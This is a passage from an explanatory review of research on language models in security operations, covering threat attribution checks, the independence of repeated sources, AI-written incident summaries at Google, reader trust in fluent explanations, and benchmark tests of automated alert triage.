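The term in square brackets is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose a model names Heron from the original evidence, then names Heron again in three of five edited versions. Ω is then 3/5, or 0.6. If Ω is below a chosen threshold, the system flags the answer as unreliable. It can also replace the original answer with the result of a vote over the edited versions that gives less weight to less certain answers.

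The vote improved the scores of all 15 models on all 28 tasks, though often only slightly. GPT-5's accuracy in naming the attacker rose by 0.021. The gains were larger for spotting false flags, which are traces that attackers plant to frame somebody else. F1 on that task rose by 0.088 for GPT-5 and by 0.115 for Mixtral 8x7B, a much older model. Meng and colleagues take this as proof that spurious correlation was the main obstacle in spotting false flags.

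The result is weaker evidence than that because the method both changes the details the model sees and takes a vote over several answers. Voting can help even when the text stays the same. The published gains are relative to a single ordinary answer. A comparison with a vote over the same number of answers to the unedited text would have shown how much the editing contributed.

Treating dates as irrelevant is also a problem. If the login at the furniture maker had happened in February, Marten would have been a much better candidate, because it was using the address then. A good model should change its answer when the date changes, but the check would penalize it for doing so. The method works only if someone already knows which details matter in a case, and that is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

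### What the remedies fixed

Meng and colleagues also designed remedies for each type of failure. Some used a program to search for relevant documents, put them in date order, group those that agreed and remove near-duplicates before the model read them. Others required the model, for example, to quote evidence for each link it claimed, and to lower its confidence or decline to answer if the conclusion rested on something incidental.

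The table shows the five most common types of failure. The "before" column combines all the models, and the other two columns show the failures that remained with both kinds of remedy in place.

| Type of failure | Before | General models, after | Security models, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar kinds of attack | 23.1% | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| Conflicting reports | 22.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Bias towards well-covered threats | 21.8% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
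| Incidental details taken as causes | 15.7% | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| Old and new evidence confused | 14.0% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Better documents helped most with contradictions. In the general models, they cut confusion between old and new evidence from 17.5% to 4.3%, while the answering rules alone cut it to 10.5%. The answering rules helped more with unfamiliar attacks, reducing these failures to 11.5% in the general models. Better documents left them at 19.6%, even though the program was supposed to fetch fresh reports on new threats. So a model can be given an accurate description of a new attack and still treat the attack as an old one.

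These improvements are large, and most of the remedies are simple enough for a security team to copy. The remedies may be less useful in practice than the table suggests, because the failure rates don't count the useful answers lost when a model declines to answer. Meng and colleagues also designed the remedies after studying these failures, so a new set of cases would be a harder test.

### Three articles with one source

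Suppose the team finds three articles that blame Heron for the October attacks. One is by the company that investigated the attacks, one is from a news site and one is from a government agency's monthly summary. Whether three sources are much better than one depends on where the news site and the agency got their information.

Say an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Heron was responsible, which is odds of 1 to 4. Assume that an article of this quality is four times as likely to blame Heron if Heron did it as if someone else did. If the three articles rest on separate investigations, each one multiplies the odds by four:

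- after one article: 1/4 × 4 = 1, or a 50% chance
- after three separate investigations: 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or a 94% chance

If the news site and the agency only repeated the company's finding, the chance is still 50%. A model that counts each article as separate evidence will rate the finding as nearly certain and cite three real links in support.

Repeating other people's findings is a normal and useful part of threat intelligence. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analyses 4,875 incidents for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, mainly from public sources. Its stated policy is to link a threat to a country only where national authorities or trusted companies have already done so, and to cite those sources. A reader who follows the footnotes can see when the agency is repeating a company's finding rather than confirming it independently, but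 a model can't if the program that prepares its input has removed the footnotes.

Meng and colleagues recommend using several publishers and removing near-identical reports, which would catch only some of this. The three articles about Heron come from three publishers, and a journalist who rewrites the finding will produce a text that is no longer near-identical. For each claim, the team needs to record who first observed it and how. The record for the October attacks would then show that all three articles rely on the same company.

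ENISA (2026) states that AI had a limited role in collecting and processing data for its latest threat report, that experts reviewed all the output, and that every cited reference was accessible at publication. Accessible references help, but someone still has to open each one to check whether it supports the claim and whether its author investigated the attack or read about it elsewhere.

### When an old fact wins

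The MOVEit case includes this kind of error too. Meng and colleagues report that the attack was first blamed on a group called Silence because of its association with Truebot, a program that installs other malware. Later evidence pointed only to Cl0p, a different group, but the older link prevailed. A language model can easily make this mistake because a well-known association probably appears many times in its training data, while the correction may appear only once, in a document in its context window.

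Outdated risk assessments cause similar problems. Criminals made little use of Zerologon (CVE-2020-1472), a flaw in Windows servers, just after its disclosure, and many datasets listed it as low risk. Attackers later used it widely, including in ransomware attacks. The early low rating and a later high rating were both reasonable when written, but a model that reads them together without dates may settle on medium risk, which was too low once attackers had adopted the flaw.

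Telling the model to prefer the newest document solves only part of the problem. Boutemeur and colleagues note that public reports on spying campaigns typically appear six months to more than four years after the events, so a report published this week may describe addresses that the spies gave up in 2023. Also, if a news site writes about Marten's address again in November, the February finding will look like the most recent evidence about the furniture maker's intruder. To avoid that, the team has to store the date someone saw the address in use as well as the publication date.

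### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

Most standard tests in this field are much tidier than this. CTIBench (Alam and colleagues, 2024), one of the benchmarks Meng and colleagues drew on, includes multiple-choice questions about threats and tasks in which models match vulnerabilities to the underlying type of weakness, predict their severity, and name the attacker from a description of an attack.

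*CyberSOCEval* (2025) is closer to daily work. Half of it tests whether a model can interpret records of what malware did in a sandbox, an isolated test system. In the other half, on threat intelligence, the model answers questions about a real threat report, such as what tactics the attackers used or which industries they targeted. It gets the report's pages as images, so it has to read the diagrams and tables as well as the text.

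A question can have several correct options, and the model has to select all of them and no others. A question with six options has 63 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 1.6% of the time. Guessing on all the threat intelligence questions would score about 1.7%. The models tested at release scored roughly 43% to 53%, but they were 2025 models, and their scores are a poor guide to how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do.

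Exact scoring is strict, so *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) also describes the Jaccard score, which gives partial credit. It divides the number of options that are both correct and selected by the number that are either correct or selected. If A, C and D are correct, a model that selects A and C gets 2/3 instead of zero, and one that selects A, C, D and E gets 3/4. As with F1, which answer is better depends on whether a wrong item or a missing one does the team more harm.

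Under either measure, the test writers have already done much of the analyst's job by choosing the report, making sure it contains the answer and writing the options. The furniture maker's analyst has to find the reports, decide which to trust and notice when two of them have the same origin, and questions about a single report can't test those skills.

A list of options also tends to leave out attackers nobody has described yet. The 89% accuracy that Meng and colleagues measured has the same limitation, because the models chose from a list of known groups. In a real investigation, the attacker may not be on any list, and a model that always picks the closest match will then name the wrong group.

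Ticking an option also doesn't require the model to say how sure it is. Boutemeur and colleagues use a fixed scale of probability words to separate their own assessments from what other sources reported. The degree of certainty matters to the furniture maker, whose customers want to know who has their contracts. "Possibly Heron" and "almost certainly Heron" would earn the same mark in a multiple-choice test, but the company could responsibly tell its customers only the first.

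## Summarising 50 real incidents at Google

When the furniture maker's team closes the case, someone has to summarise it in a few sentences for the managing director, the lawyers and the insurer, who won't read the logs. This looks like the safest job to give a language model, because the investigation is over and the model only has to shorten the findings in the ticket (the running record that analysts keep of a case).

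Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested this at Google with 18 of its security analysts, 12 of whom had at least ten years' experience. They used 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, coin mining (using someone else's computer to produce cryptocurrency), exposed credentials, malware and phishing. The analyst who handled each incident had already written a summary, probably without help from a language model, given the early dates. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model released in 2024, wrote the AI summaries.

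### What the model had to work with

The model received the whole ticket except the final summary. Its input included the reason for the alert, labels for suspected causes, details of the software involved, and the analysts' comments in chronological order. In one paraphrased ticket, the analyst notes a spike in network traffic, confirms that someone has taken over the machine, finds a weak password and a malicious scheduled job, and records that the owner has deleted the machine.

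Analysts write these comments during the investigation, so a ticket can contain guesses that later turned out to be wrong. The furniture maker's ticket might include "user at trade fair in Poznań, login looks fine" and, forty comments later, a note that the trip never happened. A summariser has to recognise that the later comment corrects the earlier one. Google (2024) encountered this problem when developing prompts for incident summaries. With early versions of the prompts, the model had trouble sticking to the latest updates and treated hypotheses as conclusions.

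The study's prompt asked for two or three sentences that a junior colleague could understand, covering what happened, what the investigation found, what people did about it and the current status. It included two good examples and told the model to stick to facts, make no assumptions and avoid technical words. Some of these instructions may have caused errors. A model told to avoid technical words will probably drop technical details, and one told to report the current status or next steps may invent them if the ticket contains none.

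### Human and AI summaries compared

Fifteen analysts read tickets and chose between the human and the AI summary, which appeared in random order without labels. They made 211 comparisons and preferred the human summary in 128 (61%) and the AI summary in 83 (39%). They also explained each choice, and the researchers counted the problems the analysts mentioned.

| Type of incident | Preferred the human summary | AI summary missed important details | AI summary had factual errors |
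|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Coin mining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Exposed credentials | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 35% | 42% |

About four analysts judged each pair of summaries, so these counts can include the same error several times. They may also leave out errors, because the analysts were explaining a preference and were not told to list every mistake.

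Many of the errors were small changes to a true story. One AI summary implied that security software had stopped malware before it ran, but the first stage had run and the software had blocked only the second. Another gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. In a third, a support engineer told a user to change their credentials, but the ticket showed only that a security analyst had recommended this to the engineer.

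Other statements had no basis. Analysts quoted by Kramer and colleagues found a guess about how a key had leaked, a false claim that the team was working with a manufacturer, and another that the project's owner was "working to improve security measures", which the ticket didn't mention. The last two would wrongly reassure a manager that someone was dealing with a problem.

The omissions could matter as much. In one case of an exposed key, the AI summary left out the human summary's statement that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using it. A lawyer deciding whether to notify customers would probably look for that statement first.

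In 41% of the comparisons, analysts praised the AI summary for including relevant details, many of which the human author had left out. One human summary, for instance, didn't mention how the attacker had got in or that the attacker had created several accounts. But analysts pointed out factual errors in the human summaries in only 4% of comparisons. In one of these, the analyst complained of "many hallucinations", apparently believing that a model had written the summary.

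### AI drafts edited by analysts

The results were much better when an analyst edited the AI summary. In a second experiment, 15 analysts wrote 142 summaries, 75 by editing an AI draft and 67 from scratch. Two analysts who had not yet taken part then compared each edited draft with the original human summary. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the original in 17 (11%) and rated the two about equal in the other 17. They preferred the edited drafts by a wide margin for all five types of incident.

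This is good evidence that a model and an analyst together can produce a better summary than the one Google had on file. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the model. The original writers had produced their summaries during ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, while the participants had instructions listing what a good summary contains. The edited drafts were also longer, with a median of 345 characters compared with 264 for the originals. The researchers do not report how the edited drafts compared with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch under the same conditions, or how many errors remained after editing.

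Analysts corrected facts in at least 59% of the drafts and added details to at least 72%. The median edit changed 27% of the text, though a quarter of the drafts needed almost no changes. One draft described contractors as employees and wrongly stated that investigators had identified an affected user. It also said the ticket was closed because no action was needed, when investigators had closed it for lack of data.

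Even so, analysts found editing easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. They took 250 seconds on average with a draft and 310 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Google had earlier reported a time saving of 51% across 300 summaries. The later study may have found a smaller saving partly because analysts first had to read an unfamiliar ticket, and a draft does little to shorten that step.

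Of the 13 analysts who answered a final survey, seven preferred working from drafts and five preferred writing alone. Those who disliked the drafts mostly complained about having to check facts. One analyst also valued writing the summary as a last check that the team had followed every lead and that the story made sense from beginning to end. Analysts who edit a finished draft may not check these things.

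### Why a fluent summary hides its errors

In one draft, the model reported that someone had tried to break into a Google Cloud project, that the investigation had confirmed a compromise, and that the affected machine had been shut down and deleted as a result. The analyst who edited the draft added that the machine had been running the Wannacrypt malware and that the intruder had most likely used a weak administrator password. A reader without the ticket would have had no reason to think the original draft was missing anything.

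A statement's grammar and structure don't show whether it is true. "The software blocked the malware before it ran" and "the software blocked the malware after its first stage ran" are equally good English, and only the ticket shows which is right. A language model learns how incident summaries usually sound, and it can write a plausible one from very little evidence. Google found that when a ticket contained hardly any text, its model invented most of the summary, so the company stopped using the model on inputs shorter than 200 tokens.

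Good writing used to be a slightly better sign that a summary was accurate, because a clear summary takes a person time and an author who hasn't understood a case tends to write vaguely. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes how readers use ease of reading as a cue to truth, and argues that they still do, even though fluent text now takes almost no effort to produce. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

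Omissions are particularly hard to notice because nothing in the text points to them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. Even the 39% overstates how many omissions they noticed, since readers also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Readers who missed an error trusted the explanation almost as much as a sound one.

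Park and colleagues point out that some of those readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. But six AI models given the same task were also worse at spotting omissions, catching 30% to 68% of them compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. A prompt aimed at omissions raised their detection to 90% but also caused false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

This may be why Google's analysts mentioned factual errors more often than omissions when they compared summaries, but added details more often than they corrected facts when they had to finish the drafts themselves. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) also found that omissions were the more common problem. Of the 80 summaries of software bug reports it examined, about 48% had missing information and 12% had fabricated content.

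An invented cause can make a summary easier to read. Suppose the furniture maker's team knows that someone controlled the file-transfer server and that the backup account's password was stored there, but has no log of how the intruder got in. An accurate summary would be awkward: "An intruder controlled the server by Thursday. We don't know how they reached it. They probably found the backup password there." A model could write instead: "An intruder exploited an unpatched flaw in the internet-facing server, which gave them the backup password." The second version is shorter and leaves no questions open, but the server was never on the internet. The intruder reached it through the VPN with Ana's password, and people who read the second version would have no reason to look there.

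### How wording and length affect readers' confidence

Experiments on readers support the idea that presentation can raise confidence without making people better at spotting errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. One part of the study varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations made readers more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

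The long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, while guessing gives 0.5.

Later work suggests that shorter text isn't always safer. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 people GPT-5 answers of 42 to 150 words, some with planted errors. Readers caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones, though with so few people these estimates are rough. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither length nor readability predicted how persuasive an answer was. But the experiment changed the tone and content of the answers at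 the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

The evidence on confident wording is more consistent. Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence considerably, whichever model had written the answer. Park and colleagues inserted words such as "definitely" or "perhaps" into otherwise identical explanations. Readers reported errors in 50% of the hedged versions, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones, but rated their trust in all three about the same. Confident wording can therefore make people less critical without increasing their trust.

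More cautious wording helps only where the model's confidence is low. When Steyvers and colleagues selected answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers judged the answers more accurately. A security team would first need a reliable way to measure that confidence, and the models' own statements of it were unreliable in Qian's tests on threat reports.

Explanations can also discourage further questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI answer. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, 78% of responses agreed with it, and people were inclined to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, agreement rose to 83%, and they were inclined to ask a follow-up only 28% of the time. Wrong answers misled people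 less when the explanation contradicted itself. Links to sources, given without an explanation, lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68%, though people clicked a link only about 28% of the time.

Another possible remedy is to present arguments on both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people to judge AI answers to hard science problems, where half the answers were wrong. People who saw arguments for and against the answer judged 60.4% correctly, compared with 58.3% for those who saw only supporting arguments and 53.8% for those who saw no explanation. The paper concludes that only the two-sided version really helped, but people who read the model's raw reasoning also scored 60.4%. With 25 people in each group, the differences are too small to establish which approach works best.

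Most of these readers were members of the public answering trivia, exam or moral questions. An experienced analyst may be harder to mislead about a familiar kind of attack, but a managing director reading the same summary probably isn't.

### What may have changed since Gemini 1.5 Flash

The 42% error rate comes from one small model with one prompt, so it can't be applied to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Kramer and colleagues ran their tests before Google's next generations of models were available, and the tickets were too sensitive to send to another company's model. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to the model they tested, and 15.85% for GPT-4o on a general summarisation test. That test didn't use security tickets, and its rates don't include omissions.

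Checking each statement against evidence can reduce inventions further. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, built a system that breaks an incident report into individual claims, compares them with structured records of the attack and rewrites the report if too few match. The score is simple:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the report

In tests, the share of unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08. But the formula can't detect omissions. A report with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9, and it would score 1 if its author deleted everything except one supported claim.

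The Google study also covers only one company, which tested its own model on its own staff. The five types of incident make up about half of what these analysts investigate. Another company's tickets may be much less orderly.

The analysts who compared the summaries also had the ticket open, which most readers don't. In an earlier blind test, Google showed its security teams 50 human and 50 AI summaries, and the AI ones scored 10% higher. Google doesn't say whether those raters could see the tickets. If they couldn't, that might explain why they preferred the AI summaries, but the prompt and the incidents may also have differed between the two tests.

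Checking a summary against the ticket helps only if the ticket is right. If the furniture maker's investigators never learn that Ana cancelled her trip, their ticket will still list her as being in Poznań on the night of the login. A summary that repeats this error would match the ticket, so neither an analyst nor a program comparing the two would catch it.

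## Deciding whether 1,247 alerts were attacks

Google's analysts wrote their summaries after somebody had investigated the incident. Analysts close most alerts at triage, before any such investigation. A mistake at triage is harder to correct than one in a summary. Once the furniture maker's analyst has closed the alert for the 02:14 login, nobody has a reason to look at the file-transfer server until a customer calls.

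*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could decide if an alert was an attack. In its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, the model receives one alert and has to find everything else by searching a SIEM. An earlier triage test, described in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), supplies the recorded network traffic along with the alert. ALERT-BENCH is closer to an analyst's job, because much of that job is knowing what to search for.

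### Four days at a simulated company

The alerts come from a simulated office network with a mail server, a file share and an internal website. *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) describes how programs imitate the employees while an attacker scans the network, breaks into the website through a faulty WordPress plugin and takes control of the server. Tsegai and colleagues chose the version with the fewest alerts, which has ten simulated employees and runs for four days. The Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Alert Data Set* contains 45,544 alerts for that version.

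Tsegai and colleagues replayed the logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 alerts. The attack caused 225 of them. The other 1,022 were harmless, mostly successful logins to the mail server and routine notices about network traffic. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two scans of the website, one that guessed the names of pages and folders (126 alerts) and one that looked for weaknesses in WordPress (94). Three more came from scans for running services, and two from when the attacker gained administrator rights.

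The model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It could search for alerts by rule, machine and time, look up a user or network address, count events, and look for unusual patterns. At the end of each investigation, it had to decide whether to close the alert or escalate it to an analyst.

### Five ways of organising the same model

Tsegai and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 under five commonly used procedures, giving it the same alerts and search tools each time. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates.

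| Procedure | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each guided by the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then criticism of its own decision | 115 | 65 |
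| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that the model writes and answers | 158 | 69 |

The simplest procedure did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. It also used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert, compared with 28,000 for Self-Consistency and 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

The five procedures often missed different attacks. Of the attacks, 32 were caught by all five procedures, 199 were caught by at least one, and 26 were missed by all five. A team could run all five and escalate every alert that any of them flagged. That would raise recall from 60% to 88%, but produce 143 false alarms and multiply the cost.

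Tsegai and colleagues ran each procedure once per alert, and only on GPT-4.1. The miss rates therefore don't indicate how often Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would miss attacks.

### When a search finds nothing

A search can run without error and find nothing even though an intruder was there. An agent investigating the 02:14 login might search the file server's log for Ana's name and find nothing because the intruder read the files through the backup account. A search of the right log can also come back empty if the agent gets the time zone wrong, or if the log was on the file-transfer server, which deletes its logs after seven days.

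GPT-4.1 tended to treat an empty search result as a sign of safety. Under ReAct, it found no records for 70 of the attack alerts and closed 69 of them. It found at least one record for the other 155 and closed 47. Under Direct-Prompt, it closed 44 of the 55 attack alerts for which it found nothing and 47 of the 170 for which it found something. ReAct therefore missed 25 more attacks than Direct-Prompt, and the entire difference came from alerts for which the searches were empty.

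Across the five procedures, the model closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Of these, 211 were attacks, or 18.4%. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing these alerts was about as safe as closing alerts picked at random. In odds, the way the Heron example weighed its evidence:

- before any search: 225 attacks to 1,022 harmless alerts, or 0.220
- closed after empty searches: 211 attacks to 937 harmless alerts, or 0.225

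Harmless alerts and attacks produced empty searches about equally often, so an empty search gave almost no information about whether an alert was an attack. Among the alerts the model closed even though its searches had found something, roughly 9% were attacks.

More searching didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned results, but only 11.9% after two searches returned nothing. It also averaged fewer successful searches before closing an alert (0.92) than before escalating one (1.24). Some of that difference is natural, since a search that finds signs of an attack is a good reason to escalate. But a closed alert gets no further review, so the evidence for closing it ought to be at least as good as the evidence for escalating it.

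Empty searches explain only part of the misses. Across the five procedures, the model missed attacks 602 times, and in 391 of those cases it had found at least one record. The comparison also can't rule out that the attacks with empty searches were harder to judge for other reasons.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites work showing that agents treat an empty result as data, and that an explicit error message stops them inventing answers when a tool fails. That remedy won't work for a SIEM search, because the software can't detect that the agent searched for the wrong thing. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents reacted more strongly when somebody made a claim about a missing record than when the record was just missing. GPT-5.6 tended to answer "no" when Tran and Saparov asked about long chains of citations, which also suggests that newer models can mistake an unfinished search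 for a negative finding.

### Why self-review made the decisions worse

Both procedures that asked the model to check its work ended up with more errors. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions during its review, correcting 16 wrong ones and spoiling 79 right ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong decisions and spoiled 132 right ones.

Self-Refine mostly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, while the number of attacks caught fell by six. Chain-of-Verification added 53 false alarms and also reduced the number of attacks caught by 54.

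Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without finding a new record, so the model was usually just reinterpreting what it had already read. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported the same weakness in much older models, which struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Such feedback might be the result of running code or, in a SOC, a log the model hasn't yet opened.

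The reviews also did harm because most of the decisions they checked were already right. Before its review, Self-Refine had about 1,130 right decisions and 117 wrong ones. The review changed 14% of the wrong decisions and 7% of the right ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart, but it needed to be far more selective to fix more decisions than it spoiled. Chain-of-Verification changed 21% of its wrong decisions and 12% of its right ones, and it also spoiled more than it fixed.

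Tsegai and colleagues blame the shared conversation, in which the reviewer reads the reasoning it is supposed to question. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts) and asked a model to find them. A review in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh session's score could be due to chance. A new conversation may help, but the model still reviewed poorly in one.

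### How AIDA divides the work

Tsegai and colleagues designed a sixth system, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), around these failures. It splits the investigation between three language-model roles and an ordinary program:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and decides what to search for. The Executor, which is the ordinary program, runs each search and records the result in a ledger that allows no later changes. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
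2. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit to a decision, cite the evidence for it and state its confidence.
3. The Adversary, working in a separate conversation, receives the decision and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for records that contradict the decision and for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge weighs the decision and the challenge against the evidence. It then closes the alert, escalates it or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

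The Judge applies a stricter standard to closing an alert than to escalating one. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate. It can close an alert only if there is a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or if the investigation was complete enough to justify stopping, and not just because a search found nothing.

In one example, a simulated employee called Rebecca Blake logs in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist calls this an attack, with 95% confidence, because the logins seem too close together for a person. The Adversary points out that all seven came from the same internal address, that none failed, and that mail programs often reconnect like this. The Judge finds no concrete evidence of an attack and correctly closes the alert.

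On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the attacks, or 3.1%, and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, barely more than the share that were attacks. Its F1 was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. An average investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The stricter standard might not have helped Ana. AIDA had no access to calendars, though Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding information about accounts, machines and planned maintenance. If the ledger had included Ana's calendar, an entry for a trade fair in Poznań would have looked like a positive reason to close the alert. The Adversary might have asked for proof that she had travelled, but all three roles could have accepted the entry, as the human analyst did.

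### Which part of AIDA reduced the misses

The debate between the roles did less to reduce missed attacks than the design suggests. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it correctly dismissed a harmless alert that the Strategist had escalated. These decisions prevented false alarms but caught no missed attacks. With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never ordered a second round.

Tsegai and colleagues removed roles one at a time and repeated the test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks.

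| Roles in use | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system while using less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the other two roles reduced false alarms from five to one, but that could be due to chance in a test this small. Removing only the Judge, however, made the full system measurably worse. For a SOC mainly worried about missed attacks, the version with a Strategist and a Judge looks at least as good as the one with all three roles.

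Most of the improvement over Direct-Prompt probably comes from how the Strategist searches and from its instructions. Under those instructions, dismissing an attack is a worse mistake than escalating a harmless alert, the Strategist should try different searches when the first ones find little, and a lack of supporting events is "not evidence the alert is benign". The instructions also cover scans whose only sign may be in the alert itself, such as the name of the attacker's tool, which can be enough to escalate.

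That advice suits this test very well, since scans account for nearly all the attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. No alert appeared in both sets, but alerts from one scan look much alike, so the instructions may work less well on a different kind of attack. A fairer comparison would give Direct-Prompt the same instructions, to test whether the division into roles improves the results.

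AIDA also depends heavily on the underlying model. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, it scored an F1 of 0.952 on the 300 alerts, the same as with GPT-4.1. With the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, it scored 0.717. Gemma 4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098, and its extra rounds of investigation corrected 18 wrong decisions but changed 33 correct ones to wrong.

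A second scenario, from the same family of simulated networks but with a wider range of attacks, gives some reassurance. Only 20 of its 337 sampled alerts were attacks, and AIDA caught 19 of them with two false alarms. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker's scan had requested only once, so the search returned just the original alert. All three roles then agreed to close the alert. A separate conversation can remove the influence of earlier reasoning, but the Adversary and Judge still depend on what the Strategist finds.

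### A rule that beats every system

Sorting the 1,247 alerts by the detection rule that raised them reveals a weakness in the benchmark.

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server returned an error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one address | 33 | 0 |
| All other rules | 5 | 1,022 |

A program that escalated every alert from the two web-error rules and closed everything else would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 220/225, or 0.978. It would need no language model or searches, and its F1 would be about 0.99, compared with AIDA's 0.958.

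The rule works because scanning software requests thousands of pages that don't exist, each of which produces a server error, while the simulated employees apparently caused hardly any such errors. The sample contains none caused by employees. In a real company, old bookmarks and broken links cause the same errors every day. Landauer and colleagues had already given both rules the highest possible score in 2023, for firing during the attacker's scans in all eight of their scenarios with few or no false alarms.

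AIDA's high F1 is therefore weak evidence that it can investigate attacks in general. It caught 217 of the 220 web-scan alerts but only one of the other five attack alerts. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate reliably, but they are the only attack alerts in the sample that the two rules don't pick out.

The weakness does not excuse the mistakes made under the five procedures. Nobody could write the winning rule without seeing the answers, and GPT-4.1 had no way of knowing that web errors were always part of the attack here. But it still closed many alerts without a good reason. The findings on empty searches and self-review remain useful because they compare the same model's behaviour on the same alerts. The benchmark can't show how often the model would make these mistakes in a network where harmless web errors are common.

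Counting alerts also makes some misses look more serious than they were. The 220 web alerts came from two scans, and an analyst who received one alert from a scan would probably look up the address and find the rest. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 alerts from one scan and 47 from the other, so analysts would have had plenty of chances to notice both. Ana's login, by contrast, produced a single alert, so missing it meant missing the intruder. ALERT-BENCH doesn't test the separate task of piecing together a whole intrusion from many records.

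Future comparisons should include simple methods, such as ranking alerts by severity. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked the Wazuh alerts from the original version of the same scenario by the severity level of each alert's detection rule. A randomly chosen attack alert ranked above a randomly chosen harmless one about 99% of the time. But severity was no better than guessing on data from a real company's servers, where the researchers had staged an attack, so the 99% result reflects the scenario more than the usefulness of severity as a guide.

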